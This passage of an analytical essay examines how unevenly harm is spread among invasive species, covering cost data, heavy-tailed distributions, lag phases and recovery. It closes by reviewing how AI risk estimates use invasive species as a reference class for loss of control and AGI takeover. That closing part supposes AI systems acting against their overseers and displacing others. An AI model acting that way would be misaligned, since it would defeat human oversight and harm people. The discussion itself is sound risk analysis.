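where $z_p$ is the value that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds with probability $p$. For the worst 1%, $z_p$ is 2.33. A Pareto with $a = 1.2$ gives them $0.01^{1/6}$, or 46% of the total, and a lognormal with $\sigma = 2$ gives them $\Phi(-0.33)$, or 37%.

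| | Exponential | Pareto, a = 1.2 | Lognormal, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total from the worst 10% | 33% | 68% | 76% |
| Share from the worst 1% | 6% | 46% | 37% |
| Share from the worst 0.1% | 0.8% | 32% | 14% |
| Mean divided by median | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.4 |
| Species that cost less than the mean | 63% | 88% | 84% |

The worst 10% of species cause a larger share of total harm under this lognormal than under the Pareto, but the worst 0.1% cause a smaller share. A researcher with data on a few hundred species could easily fail to tell the two distributions apart, even though they imply very different chances of an extreme disaster.

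### Averages from small samples

If costs follow the Pareto distribution in the table and the minimum is $1 million, the median species costs $1.8 million and the mean is $6 million. The mean is the right number for predicting the total cost of thousands of species, but it overstates the cost of a typical one.

The mean cost per species is also hard to estimate. The worst 1% of species cost $278 million each on average. A random sample of ten species has a 90% chance of including none of them, and its average will then be about $3.2 million, little more than half the true mean. If the sample includes one, its average will be about $31 million, five times the true mean.

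Larger samples improve the estimate only slowly. If $a$ is 1 or less, they don't help, because the mean is infinite and the sample average tends to keep growing as more species are added.

### The costliest species

In 2000, the International Union for Conservation of Nature published a list of 100 of the world's worst invasive species to raise public awareness. Cuthbert and colleagues compared the species on the updated list with the others in InvaCost:

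| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Species with reliable, observed costs | 60 | 463 |
| Total cost | $148.9 billion | $163.2 billion |
| Median cost per species | $43 million | $0.53 million |
| Mean cost per species | $2.5 billion | $0.35 billion |
| Share of total from the ten costliest | 91% | 72% |

The median listed species cost 80 times as much as the median unlisted one. But 90 unlisted species cost more than the median listed species, and the ten most costly unlisted species averaged $11.7 billion each, over four times the average for listed species.

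One reason is that the list allows only one species per genus. It includes the Asian tiger mosquito, so it leaves out the yellow fever mosquito, which is apparently the costliest unlisted species. The compilers also wanted to cover many kinds of organism and gave a lot of weight to biodiversity, so the list does not rank species by cost.

No simple curve fits the 463 unlisted species well. A Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.1 and a lognormal with a $\sigma$ of about 2.6 both give the ten costliest species the right share of the total. But the mean is about 6 times the median in that Pareto and 29 times in that lognormal, compared with 660 times in the data. The data include many tiny costs, the smallest $4, which presumably come from single bills and don't cover everything a species costs.

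National data have a further problem, which is that most of the money isn't tied to any one species. Fantle-Lepczyk, Haubrock and colleagues (2022), in *Economic costs of biological invasions in the United States*, counted $1.22 trillion of reliable, observed costs since 1960 but could assign only $326 billion (27%) to particular species. (Even the total is doubtful. It is almost as large as the filtered total for the whole world, and it includes $896 billion of damage. Turbelin, Cuthbert and colleagues (2023), in *Biological invasions are as costly as natural hazards*, used a later version of InvaCost and found $467.5 billion of US damage between 1980 and 2019.)

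In some US regions, recorded costs appear extremely concentrated in a few species. Leafy spurge, a rangeland weed, accounts for 93% of the costs recorded specifically for the Midwest. The three costliest species in the West account for half of the costs there, while the three costliest in the Southeast account for only 7%, perhaps because records there seldom name a single species.

Harm is spread even more unevenly among reptiles. In *Global economic costs of herpetofauna invasions*, the brown tree snake accounts for 99% of the $3.49 billion in observed costs from invasive reptiles worldwide. Yet Fantle-Lepczyk and colleagues put the cost of all invasive reptiles in the United States, including Guam, at only $1.21 billion. How researchers treat a few large records can change the total for an entire class of animals.

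The American bullfrog accounts for 96% of the $6.27 billion total cost of invasive amphibians, but nearly all of its share is a prediction of what managing it in Europe could cost. The $71 million in costs that people have actually borne is spread much less unevenly, though the cane toad still accounts for 61% of it and the coqui frog for 26%.

### Forest insects in the United States

Cost databases leave out most species, but *Economic Impacts of Non-Native Forest Insects in the Continental United States* (Aukema, Leung and colleagues, 2011) starts from a list of all 455 alien insects known to feed on forest trees and to have established in the continental United States. Only 62 of them (14%) had done noticeable damage.

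Aukema and colleagues grouped the insects by how they feed and worked out detailed costs for the worst species in each of the three main groups. These were the emerald ash borer, which tunnels into ash trees, the hemlock woolly adelgid, which sucks sap, and the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars eat leaves. They had no costs for the other species, so they sorted these into low and intermediate damage classes. The worst species marked the start of the high class. They then fitted four families of curves (gamma, Weibull, lognormal and power) to the number of species in each class and averaged the results, giving more weight to curves that fitted better.

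On this estimate, the 71 borers cost local governments $1.7 billion a year, and the emerald ash borer alone causes half of that. The adelgid causes 39% of what the 192 sap feeders cost local governments, and the gypsy moth causes 29% of what the 155 leaf eaters cost them.

The curves also give the chance that the next species to invade will be at least as costly as the worst one so far. For borers, this is 3.4%, though the 90% credible interval runs from 0.4% to 7.2%. If about 11 new borers establish in a decade, the chance that at least one of them is as bad as the emerald ash borer is

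$$1 - (1 - 0.034)^{11} \approx 32\%$$

which is the ten-year risk that Aukema and colleagues report. They add that international rules on treating wooden packaging, in which many borers travel, may reduce it.

This is a much better basis for estimating rare harm than a list of notorious pests, because it includes the 393 species that did no noticeable damage. But it is weak evidence for a heavy tail, because counts in three broad classes do little to distinguish lognormal curves, which have a heavy tail, from gamma curves, which don't. Any estimate of harm beyond the worst known species depends mainly on which curves the researchers considered.

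The more recent *Objective risk assessment of bark and ambrosia beetles non‐indigenous to North America* rated the impact of all 60 alien species of these beetles in the continental United States on a nine-point scale. Most (57%) got the lowest rating, and only six got 5 or more. The ratings are clearly skewed, but they can't show whether harm has a heavy tail because the scale stops at 9.

### Attempts to fit the tail

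At least one study has fitted a tail to invaders' ecological impacts. Ricciardi, Palmer and Yan (2011), in *Should Biological Invasions Be Managed as Natural Disasters?*, collected 219 invasions that had caused 643 local extinctions between them. They plotted the number of invasions, $y$, against the number of local extinctions that each caused, $x$, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line by least squares. The result was a power law:

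$$y = 33.6\,x^{-0.97}$$

Ricciardi and colleagues point out that many natural disasters have a similar exponent, including earthquakes measured by rupture area. Turbelin and colleagues rely on this study when they write that invasions share the highly skewed distribution of natural hazards.

The fit is not very reliable. Gillespie (2014), in *Fitting heavy tailed distributions*, calls estimating an exponent from this kind of plot "a very poor technique", partly because the fit gives a point based on one invasion as much weight as a point based on dozens. The fit also leaves out any extinction count that no invasion produced, because zero has no logarithm.

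The line doesn't match the totals. If $y$ is the number of invasions that caused exactly $x$ local extinctions, the line gives about 34 invasions with one extinction and three or four with ten. To account for all 219 invasions, it would have to extend to invasions that each eliminated more than 200 native species, which would imply about 9,000 local extinctions instead of 643. The true decline is probably steeper, which would mean a lighter tail.

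Ricciardi and colleagues also don't report comparing a power law with a lognormal or any other distribution. Ecologists have often skipped this comparison. James and Plank (2007), in *On fitting power laws to ecological data*, found that ten of the studies they reviewed had made it, and that at least two of those had used invalid methods.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a power law or a lognormal better fits the costs of individual invasive species. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) made this comparison for IT projects and found that the power law fit their overruns clearly better. Ricciardi and colleagues expected the costs of invasive species to follow the same pattern as extinctions but didn't check. When applied to these costs, "heavy-tailed" therefore describes how concentrated the observed costs are, and the shape of the tail is still unknown.

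### Range, abundance and effect per individual

There is a theoretical reason to expect a heavy tail. The National Academies' *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) sets out a formula from Parker and colleagues (1999) for an invader's total impact:

$$I = R \times A \times E$$

$R$ is the area the species occupies, $A$ is its abundance there, and $E$ is its effect per individual or per unit of biomass.

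Multiplying the factors makes extreme values much more extreme. Suppose that the three factors are independent and that each equals 1 for 90% of species and 10 for the rest. Then 73% of species have an impact of 1, but one in 1,000 scores 10 on all three factors and has an impact of 1,000. The 2.8% of species that score 10 on at least two factors account for 54% of the total impact.

The same thing happens with smoother distributions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

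$$\ln I = \ln R + \ln A + \ln E$$

If each factor is lognormal with $\sigma = 1.15$ and the three are independent, their product is lognormal with $\sigma = \sqrt{3 \times 1.15^2} \approx 2$. The worst 1% of species would then account for 12% of the total on any one factor but 37% of the total impact. A product can have a heavy tail even when none of its factors does, so the exponential pattern in the number of sites doesn't rule out a heavy tail in total impact.

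Abundance does seem to vary in the required way. *Commonly Rare and Rarely Common* found that, across more than 24,000 populations of 121 aquatic species, 17 of them invasive, both invasive and native species were scarce in most places and abundant in a few. The average abundance of the invasive species was 6% of the maximum. *Feasibility as a moving target* (2026) found heavy-tailed fluctuations in species' biomass in two datasets on ecological communities, though the tests did not significantly favour either a power law or a lognormal.

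The effect per individual is the hardest factor to measure, according to the National Academies. It may also change with abundance. *The relationship between invader abundance and impact* (2018) notes that impacts generally rise with abundance, but that ecologists poorly understand the shape of the relationship. If an invader does little damage until it passes a threshold, or does most of its damage while still scarce, multiplying abundance by a fixed effect per individual gives the wrong answer.

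The tail is also heavier if widespread species tend to do more damage per individual than if the two factors are independent. Ricciardi and Cohen found almost no correlation between spread and impact, which suggests that widespread species don't do more damage per individual. Among insects, however, *Invasive alien insects represent a clear but variable threat to biodiversity* found that each additional country where a species has established raises the odds of a more severe maximum impact by 3%. Twenty additional countries would raise the odds by about 80%. But a species in more countries has also had more chances to do severe damage that ecologists observe, so its effect per individual may be no greater.

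### How much of the concentration comes from research effort

Some of the concentration may arise because researchers study some species more than others. Cats and black rats have the highest recorded costs of any invasive mammals in the United States, and Fantle-Lepczyk and colleagues note that both species are also heavily studied. After the list of 100 worst invaders was published, average annual recorded costs rose 11-fold for listed species and seven-fold for the others. Cuthbert and colleagues acknowledge that being on the list may have contributed to the rise for listed species.

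The study of reptiles and amphibians found the same link between publications and recorded costs as the UK study did. Among the species with costs, the number of publications accounted for only about 16% of the variation in observed costs.

Even well-known invaders can lack robust cost estimates. The red imported fire ant, the red swamp crayfish and Amur honeysuckle are the three invaders that ecologists have studied most in the United States, but only the fire ant has robust estimates. The notorious Asian carp have few, if any. Some very costly species may therefore be missing from the top of the distribution.

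When Soto and colleagues estimated the missing costs for 162 species, the costs were spread more evenly, at least between groups of organisms. By their figures, mammals account for 64% of the recorded damage but only 33% after the gaps are filled, while the share from plants rises from 18% to 31%. The estimates come from a model with wide error margins, but the shift toward plants makes sense because economists have studied them far less.

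Missing records are unlikely to explain all of the concentration. If the other 36,500 or so established species cost an average of $10 million each, nearly 20 times the median for unlisted species in InvaCost, the total would rise from $312 billion to $677 billion. The 20 costliest species, 0.05% of all established species, would still account for 37% of it.

### Limits on damage

The harm an invasive species can do is limited by how much there is to destroy. The emerald ash borer can't kill more ash trees than exist, and the brown tree snake could not have eliminated more native bird species than Guam had. Even a power law that fits the observed range of harm well must therefore fail somewhere above it, and the true mean must be finite.

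The limit varies from place to place, which also affects how costs differ between species. In the model by Soto and colleagues, damage rises with a country's economic output and farmland, so a moderate pest of American crops can cost more than a devastating pest in a small, poor country. The concentration of costs therefore partly reflects where invaders live, as well as how destructive they are.

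A limit on how much a species can cost can lower the average substantially, even if almost no species reaches it. In the Pareto example with a minimum of $1 million and a mean of $6 million, only about one species in 4,000 costs more than $1 billion. If no species could cost more than $1 billion, the mean would fall by about a fifth, to $4.7 million. The worst 1% of species would still account for 32% of the total, compared with 46% without the limit. Costs would remain very uneven, but the average would depend on a limit that we probably couldn't detect from a sample of a few hundred species.

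## Delays before harm appears and whether it lasts

Estimates of how many established species are harmful reflect only the harm documented so far. The figure of 9.5% of established species with documented harm is an average over plants that have had centuries to spread and insects that arrived a few years ago. Some of the recent arrivals will turn out to be harmful, but for now they count only toward the total number of established species.

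Many alien species go through a lag phase, occupying a small area for years or even centuries before expanding rapidly. Ecologists call the resulting backlog of future invasions and harm an invasion debt. *Invasion debt*, a study that tried to measure it, counts species that people are likely to introduce at current rates, introduced species that have yet to establish, land that established species have yet to invade, and impacts that have yet to grow. Only the last two concern species that are already established.

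The study estimated part of this debt for 58 acacia species introduced to South Africa. It projected that over the next 20 years, four more of them would become invasive (meaning that they spread) and each invasive species would take over another 1,075 km² on average. Clearing them would cost more than $500 million. Most of the acacias that will become invasive in southern Africa have already done so, so the number of invasive species there could stay almost the same while the area they cover grows a lot.

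### Causes of delay

A tree that takes decades to mature can't spread quickly, even on a good site. A plant that can't fertilise itself may set little seed until a suitable pollinator arrives. Other species arrive where the climate barely suits them, and spread quickly only when their seeds reach a better place or when the climate, fire frequency or land use changes. Some need many generations to adapt. Several of these things often change at once, so it is hard to tell which one ended a particular delay.

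Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024), in *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, looked for lags in herbarium records, the dated specimens that botanists have collected over centuries. They compiled 12,538 series, each covering one established plant in one of nine regions, including the United States, Australia, Japan and South Africa. They analysed the 5,711 series that had at least 15 records. Because botanists collect more in some decades than in others, they adjusted for the total number of alien specimens collected each year. They counted a plant as having a lag if the trend in its records changed and rose from then on.

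Lags turned up in 35% of the series and lasted about 40 years on average. The longest was that of the sycamore in the United Kingdom, where the first record dates from 1613 and the expansion began 320 years later. (Early herbarium records are sparse, so the exact length is doubtful.)

Ecologists had often assumed that lags were more common than this, which Robeck and colleagues blame on unsuitable statistical methods. But their method can only find lags that have ended. A plant still in its lag phase hasn't begun to expand, so the method either counts it as having no lag or excludes it for having too few records. The average lag they report is probably also too short, because a plant that arrived 60 years ago can't yet have completed a 100-year lag.

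Climate may explain the red star-thistle's lag in Australia, because botanists collected the plant in a different climate during the lag than afterwards. Feathertop Rhodes grass also had a lag there, but it grew in much the same climate throughout. Of 553 cases with enough records to compare, 81% showed a significant shift in average climate, mostly towards colder places.

Any plant that spreads will meet new climates, so Robeck and colleagues also split the records of 1,849 plants without a lag into an early and a late part. The climate shifts between the two parts were significantly smaller than the shifts in plants with a lag. Climate is therefore a plausible cause of many lags, though some plants may have reached a new climate because they were already expanding for another reason.

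A plant's traits were poor predictors of its lag. Self-fertilising annuals were less likely to have a lag, which fits the idea that some plants have to wait for pollinators. Perennials made up 63% of the plants with lags of more than 100 years, barely above their share of about 60% among all the plants in the trait analysis, though the study described them as over-represented.

Of 1,292 plant species that had established in more than one of the regions, 12% had a lag in every region, 30% had none in any, and 58% had a lag in some regions but not in others. Whether a plant has a lag therefore depends a lot on the region, and ecologists can't easily tell which species that aren't spreading now will spread later.

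### The 46-year estimate

A lag in spread isn't necessarily a lag in harm. Soto and colleagues, who estimated the missing costs of 162 invasive species, also used those costs to estimate how long damage takes to appear. They report a lag of about 46 years between a species' introduction and the peak of its damage costs. In their model, the area that counts towards a species' cost in a country changes over time:

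$$A(t) = \frac{A_{\max}}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 t')}}, \qquad t' = \max(0,\; t - b_2)$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since introduction, $A_{\max}$ is the total suitable area, and $b_2$ is the length of the lag. The area stays at its starting level until year $b_2$. If $b_1$ is positive, it then rises towards $A_{\max}$.

This kind of curve never comes down, so it has no peak. The 46 years may instead be $b_2$, the point at which costs start to climb, and the study's abstract calls it just a lag. If so, most of the damage comes even later than the word "peak" suggests.

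The estimate is rough for other reasons too. Time since introduction mattered only in the weaker of the two damage models, which explained about a third of the variation in costs. Many introduction dates are also missing. And because all 162 species had a recorded national cost, the estimate describes when costly species become costly and can't be used to predict how many other species will.

Management spending showed no lag. Soto and colleagues think this means people often act soon after the damage starts, or even before. But their models explained management spending poorly, so they could easily have missed a lag.

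### Correcting for recent arrivals

Seebens, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Biological invasions*, found that the number of alien species is rising in all groups of organisms and all regions, often at an accelerating rate. Suppose that half of the established species arrived within the last 50 years, and that these will eventually prove harmful as often as the older ones. Let $L$ be the final harmful share. Of the species that will ever be harmful, let $f$ be the fraction of the recent ones that have already shown it, and $g$ the fraction of the older ones. Then

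$$9.5\% = L \times \frac{f + g}{2}$$

If all the older species that will cause harm have already done so, and none of the recent ones have yet, the final share will be 19%, twice the observed share.

The size of $f$ depends on how the delays are distributed. Duncan (2021), in *Time lags and the invasion debt in plant naturalisations*, uses a hazard function to forecast how long plants take to establish. This function gives the chance that an event will happen in the next year if it has not happened yet, and we can apply it to harm too. If each species that will become harmful has a 1 in 46 chance of doing so in any year, the average wait is 46 years, though some species do harm at once and others only after a century.

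The table compares several assumptions, all with the recent species arriving evenly over the 50 years. In the row with a constant yearly chance, the older species are also assumed to have all arrived 100 years ago.

| Delay before harm | Recent species that have shown it (f) | Older species that have shown it (g) | Final harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 9.5% |
| 40 years for 35% of harmful species, none for the rest | 72% | 100% | 11.0% |
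| Constant yearly chance, 46 years on average | 39% | 89% | 14.9% |
| Exactly 46 years for all | 8% | 100% | 17.6% |
| More than 50 years for all recent species | 0% | 100% | 19.0% |

The frequency and length of lags in the second row come from Robeck and colleagues, and the 46 years in two other rows comes from Soto and colleagues. The choice between these studies matters a lot, and neither measured the time from arrival to first documented harm among all species that ever do harm, which is the figure we need.

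Recent arrivals probably make up less than half of established alien species. At the current rate of about 200 new alien species a year, 10,000 would arrive in 50 years, which is 27% of the 37,000 established species even if all of them established. If none of these had caused harm yet, and all the older species that will ever cause harm had already done so, the final share of harmful species would be 13%.

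Delays may also be getting shorter. Duncan predicted that more horticultural activity would shorten the time between a plant's introduction and its establishment, and found support for this in British records. More trade would then add to the invasion debt by bringing in more species, but reduce it by shortening their delays. If delays before harm are also getting shorter, recent arrivals have already caused more of their eventual harm than a 46-year delay implies.

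On the other hand, the older species may still cause much more harm. *Effects of Residence Time, Auto-Fertility and Pollinator Dependence on Reproductive Output* notes that alien plants introduced before 1492 are more common and have larger ranges than later arrivals. This suggests that some plants keep spreading for centuries, although part of the difference could exist because the less successful early arrivals died out.

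If the older invaders have already done all the harm they will do, the same correction would raise the share of established species known to have eliminated a native species from a place from 0.6% to at most 1.2%. Older invaders are less likely to have finished doing severe harm, because a native tree can live for many decades after it last produces a seedling that survives.

### Harm that grows and harm that fades

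A species graded by its worst recorded harm still counts as harmful after the damage stops. The share of species counted as harmful can therefore rise even while some of them are doing less damage.

The best evidence on which effects last comes from *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems*, a meta-analysis that Madhav Thakur of the University of Bern and three colleagues published in *Science* in October 2025. It combined 2,223 results from 775 studies, covering biodiversity and 15 ecosystem properties. According to the university's press release, reproduced in Sonnenseite's *Global study reveals tempo of invasive species' impacts*, invasive plants reduce native plant diversity, and the loss grows the longer the invader has been present. Changes in soil carbon and nitrogen often weaken after roughly 6 to 10 years.

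Time since introduction explained the changes better than latitude or simple plant traits such as leaf thickness. Having many native species did not consistently protect an ecosystem, although ecologists have long taught that it makes invasion harder. The evidence on animals and microbes was sparse, so the finding about growing losses applies mainly to plants.

Mark Sagoff objects to counting ecosystem change as damage. The meta-analysis is relevant to his objection because, if soil changes often fade while losses of native plants grow, the effects critics are most willing to dismiss are also the most likely to go away.

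Comparing old and young invasions can mislead if ecologists prefer to study old invasions that are still doing visible damage. Losses would then seem to grow with time even if many invasions had become milder. Repeated surveys of the same sites would avoid this problem.

Native species may also get better at resisting an invader, but slowly. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, a meta-analysis of alien plants present for 6 to 523 years, found that resistance from native species weakened at first, then strengthened after about 200 years. The later increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

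### Populations that boom and collapse

Some invaders multiply enormously and then crash. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017) reviewed this pattern in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* because some writers have offered it as a reason to leave troublesome invaders alone. Ecologists disagree about how common it is. Williamson called it "not common" in his 1996 book, while Davis described a decline after a period of dominance as common.

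*Severe and rapid population declines in exotic birds* (Aagaard and Lockwood, 2016) examined 68 alien bird populations in Hawaii, Puerto Rico, Los Angeles and Miami. Of these, 44 declined at some point, and 16 (24%) collapsed, meaning they fell by at least 90% within ten years and stayed low for at least three.

Measuring a fall from the highest count tends to exaggerate collapses. Suppose a population fluctuates around 1,000 birds with no trend, and counts in four years are 900, 1,400, 1,100 and 650. The drop from the peak is 54%, although the long-run average hasn't changed. Strayer and colleagues simulated many such populations and found that this method often detected busts where there were none, especially in short or noisy records. The bird study's high threshold and three-year minimum should exclude many false alarms, but its 24% figure could still be too high.

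Even a real collapse may be weak evidence that nature has brought an invader under control. People trap, poison and overharvest some invaders, and those populations might have stayed large if left alone. Other invaders decline because they damage their own habitat. In the Yangtze estuary, smooth cordgrass spread for about five years and then declined as it trapped sediment, which raised the ground out of reach of the tide.

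Native predators can also come to eat far more of an invader without reducing its numbers. In the Hudson River, the annual death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to over 99% in the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead.

Sometimes a second invader displaces the first, as the quagga mussel did to its close relative, the zebra mussel, in much of the Great Lakes. Counts of zebra mussels alone would show a boom and a bust, but the total number of alien mussels rose greatly, and so did their effect on the lakes. A later invader can also undo damage, as the comb jelly *Beroe* did in the Black Sea.

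### Recovery and permanent loss

When an invader's numbers fall, the damage lasts unless the native species can recover. They have recovered on many islands after people removed rats or cats, but a bird that is extinct everywhere, like the Guam flycatcher, cannot recover.

Even when every native species still exists somewhere, an invader can change the conditions for their return to an ecosystem. In Iceland, the alien Nootka lupin adds nitrogen to the soil. When the lupin declines, cow parsley, which is also alien and needs nitrogen-rich soil, may take its place.

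In *Beyond Control*, Fuentes-Lillo, García and colleagues (2026) studied what happened after invasive lodgepole pines were removed from Patagonian steppe and from monkey puzzle forests. Physical conditions improved, but neither the number of native plant species nor their abundance showed signs of recovery. On the steppe, other alien plants increased significantly. The study covers only the short term, so the native plants may still return. The researchers think managers will have to restore the sites as well as cut down the pines, which adds to the cost of an invasion after the invader is gone.

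## How AI risk estimates have used invasive species

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so people who estimate the chance of one often start from a reference class, a set of past cases used to set a starting probability. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) includes invasive mammals in such a class. Other writers on AI risk have mostly used invasive species to explain how a newcomer could do great harm, without asking how many newcomers do.

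### The severity term

Many AI risk estimates are about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely such scenarios are and how bad they would be.

A numerical estimate needs a figure for each. Let $A$ be the event that an AI system acts against its overseers' wishes and persists, and let $L$ be the loss that follows. Then

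$$\text{risk} = P(A) \times (\text{severity of } L \text{ given } A)$$

The second factor, the severity term, is conditional on the bad event happening, just as the harmful share of alien species is conditional on their becoming established.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the first factor into how often a harmful chain of events starts and the chance that it runs to the end, then multiplies both by the size of the harm. If criminals attempt 200 AI-assisted attacks a year, 5% succeed and each success costs $3 million (the severity term), the expected damage is $30 million a year.

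A single figure like this is ambiguous because "severity" can mean at least three different quantities. One is the chance that the loss reaches a threshold, $P(L \ge c \mid A)$. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a California law that defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The share of established invasive species that cause major harm has the same form.

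Severity can also mean the expected loss, $\mathbb{E}[L \mid A]$, which weights each possible loss by its probability, or the whole distribution of losses, $P(L > x \mid A)$ for every $x$. Murray's team aims to estimate the whole distribution. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each factor. A computer then draws one value for each factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results support statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

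The same two dangers can rank differently under these readings. Suppose one kind of AI failure has a 50% chance of killing 20 people, another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million, and otherwise neither kills anyone. The expected loss is 10 deaths for both, but only the second can exceed a threshold of 50 deaths. Seeing how much they differ requires the whole distribution.

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) discuss this problem because the Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity without saying how to combine them. They warn that expected loss can make an extreme but very unlikely harm look minimal. They argue that the Act implicitly takes a different approach, which is to sort AI systems by how bad their harms could be and estimate probabilities only for the worst.

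They also point out that some harms, such as a loss of free expression, have no natural price, so regulators may have to rank them instead. EICAT also ranks the harms caused by alien species. Ranks are enough to tell whether a harm has passed a threshold, but not to calculate an expected loss, because nobody knows how many "moderate" harms equal one "massive" harm.

A probability also depends on what counts as one event. If each AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and 1,000 systems run independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Similarly, the share of invasive species that cause major harm is the chance for each species, not the chance that at least one species causes such harm.

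Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it most on cyberattacks, which are easier to quantify. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that the methods used for nuclear reactors assume engineers can list most failures in advance. That is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI. A reference class is one of the few ways to produce a numerical estimate without a list of possible failures or a record of past ones.

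### Mammals as "relatively superintelligent" species

To get a starting probability that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction, Freitas-Groff used reference classes that included asteroid strikes, past inventions and product recalls. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the arrival of "relatively superintelligent" species.

People already use invasive species in informal arguments about AI risk. A common argument is that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, so the fate of humans could come to depend on machines. Freitas-Groff reasoned that if intelligence leads AI to seek resources and push others aside, intelligent animals should tend to do so too, which we can test by checking how often they drive other species extinct.

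Freitas-Groff included invasive species in this class because they suddenly bring abilities that are new to an ecosystem, and because stories often portray AGI as something like an invasive species. An invasive mammal does not have to be smarter than the native animals to qualify. The analysis leaves out plants and bacteria, partly because animals seem more similar to AGI and partly because research on animals was easier to find and understand.

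Invasive species kill by predation and disease, which may have little to do with how AGI would cause harm. Freitas-Groff answers this objection by arguing that in all these cases a species expands and uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and that AGI could do the same by other means.

The class contains 17 estimates of the share of other species that a newcomer eventually eliminates:

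| Newcomer | Entries | Share of other species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 16% to 67% |
| Average great ape species or genus | 5 | 2% to 17% |
| Average primate species or genus | 5 | 0.04% to 0.9% |
| Invasive mammal predator | 1 | 0.58% |
| Invasive mammal herbivore | 1 | 0% |
| Invasive mammal, from projected extinctions | 1 | 0.31% |

The human entries include the 50% of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) that died out after people reached their regions, and a projection that 15.9% of mammal species will be extinct within 100 years. The ape and primate entries are the human figures divided by the number of species or genera in each group. For example, there are eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the 50% becomes an average of 6.25% per great ape species.

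The 0.58% and the zero come from a 2004 study of island birds led by the ecologist Tim Blackburn. Each additional species of mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of having gone extinct by roughly 0.58 percentage points, and additional herbivore species did not raise it. On an island with 200 native bird species, one more predator species would eliminate about 1.2 of them on average.

The 0.31% figure combines the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky's projection of extinctions with Doherty's study of 30 invasive predators. Multiplying the 15.9% projected loss of mammals by the 58% of recent extinctions that Doherty linked to those predators, then dividing by 30, gives the same figure. If Freitas-Groff did something like this, the 0.31% is an average for predators already linked to extinctions, and the figure for a typical invasive mammal would be lower.

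### From 17 estimates to two averages

Freitas-Groff then estimated how much of this loss would happen in 50 years. Humans took thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna, but AGI might work much faster, so Freitas-Groff measured time in two ways.

On the biological clock, AGI does damage at the pace of a living species, so the human, ape and primate entries fall to zero. Assuming invasive mammals have caused extinctions at a constant rate for 200 years, 50 years brings a quarter of the loss, and the 0.58% for predators becomes about 0.15%. On the computational clock, damage depends on how much computation the newcomer has performed. AGI could perform as much computation within 50 years as all human thought so far, so every entry keeps its full value.

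Freitas-Groff then averaged the entries, giving less weight to estimates that largely repeated one another. The resulting arithmetic mean is 6.69%, about three-quarters of the document's 8.91% mean for a newcomer's whole lifetime. This ratio suggests that the computational clock received about three times the weight of the biological one.

The second average is a geometric mean of odds:

$$\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p} = \prod_i \left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

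Here $p_i$ is each estimate, $w_i$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A few large estimates can dominate an arithmetic mean, but a geometric mean gives more influence to the small ones. A single zero would make the product zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate (winsorising), which treats the harmless herbivores as slightly harmful. The geometric mean is 0.524%, about a thirteenth of the arithmetic mean.

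(A later part of the document gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same two averages. The figures probably come from different versions of the calculation.)

The invasive mammals contribute almost nothing to the 6.69%. If all 17 lifetime estimates are weighted equally, their arithmetic mean is 11.9%. The four human entries make up 82% of the total behind that mean, while the three invader entries, which average 0.30%, make up 0.4%. Removing the invaders raises the arithmetic mean to 14.4% and the geometric mean from 1.8% to 3.0%, so including them makes AGI look safer in this calculation.

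Averaging this class with the others gives a 50-year chance of extinction of 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.03% using the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and offers the results as a starting point for further adjustment. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking the estimates from the species class are too low, because absolute intelligence may matter as well as relative intelligence, but says they could be too high because people can design AGI.

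### The share of natives lost per invader

The 0.58% for predators is the share of native birds lost, on average, for each predator that people introduce. It is close to the 0.6% only by coincidence, because the 0.6% is the share of established alien species that have eliminated a native species from a place.

The average share of native species that an invasive species eliminates doesn't determine how often invasive species do severe harm, or vice versa. Suppose people introduce ten predators, each to its own island with 100 native bird species. If one predator eliminates six species and the other nine eliminate none, the average loss is 0.6% per predator, and 10% of the predators have done severe harm. If six predators eliminate one species each, the average loss is still 0.6%, but 60% of the predators have done severe harm.

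Freitas-Groff converts the average loss into a chance of human extinction by, in effect, treating humanity as a randomly chosen native species. If a newcomer eliminates 0.58% of native species, a randomly chosen one has a 0.58% chance of being eliminated. This arithmetic does not establish whether the inference to humanity is sound.

The 6.69% estimate assumes that AGI has arrived, but not that the system will act against its overseers' wishes. It therefore already includes the chance that nothing goes wrong, so it isn't a severity term either. Multiplying it by a 10% chance of loss of control, for example, would give 0.67%, but would discount for the harmless cases twice.

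### Invaders as novel self-replicators

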